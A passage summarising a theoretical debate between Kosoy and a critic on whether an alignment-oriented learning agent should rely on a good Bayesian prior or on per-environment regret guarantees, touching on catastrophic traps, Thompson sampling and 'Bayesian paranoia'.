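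The critic therefore wanted to keep both X-heaven and Y-heaven among the hypotheses and drop the requirement of low regret in each. The critic thought the agent should have a good prior and maximise expected reward under it, much as AIXI does. On this view, guarantees for each environment make sense for limited problems but not for steering a civilisation.

Kosoy replied that learning in the broad sense includes thinking, and that an agent doesn't have to try what it already has good reason to believe is harmful. People know enough from earlier layers to see that nuclear war is a bad idea. The critic answered with an agent that uses posterior (Thompson) sampling and gives a 5% probability to the hypothesis that a nuclear war would be beneficial. This agent has a 5% chance of starting a war in each interval. If its beliefs don't change, the chance of war passes one half after 14 intervals.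 Kosoy expected that a suitable agent would discard the pro-war hypothesis before starting a war, because the agent's initial peaceful policy does much worse under that hypothesis, but offered only a sketch of how this might work.

Kosoy noted that no small group could have used CFCs to destroy humanity, and that governments acted only after some of the damage was visible. The case therefore fits a world with warnings, but doesn't show what happens in a world without them.

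Kosoy also didn't want to rely on the prior alone, because a Bayesian agent can be too afraid of hell to test its beliefs, like AIXI with a dogmatic prior. Kosoy called this "Bayesian paranoia". Early experimenters with electricity and chemistry couldn't have ruled out destroying the world, but they went ahead, and it turned out well. Physicists began to worry about such experiments only when they knew enough to name specific dangers. Kosoy concluded that rationality includes some optimism, and that optimality on average doesn't explain why intelligent agents do well in the actual world.

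The critic thought that evolution could have found a good prior by trying many, but granted that it isn't obvious why any simple prior should work well in our universe for an agent with limited computing power. The proposal also doesn't include a method for finding such a prior or checking it before the agent acts, and the critic agreed that specifying the right one directly is hard.

Kosoy's assumption excludes almost nothing if it only requires that some baseline policy avoids the traps, because for any learnable class the learning algorithm itself can serve as the baseline. Kosoy suggested limiting the baseline's computing power so that the assumption would exclude more. The stronger claim, that the agent learns about each danger before encountering it, may only amount to assuming that the agent's prior is learnable, as Kosoy also conceded. Assuming learnability doesn't determine whether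 to leave out X-heaven, Y-heaven or both.
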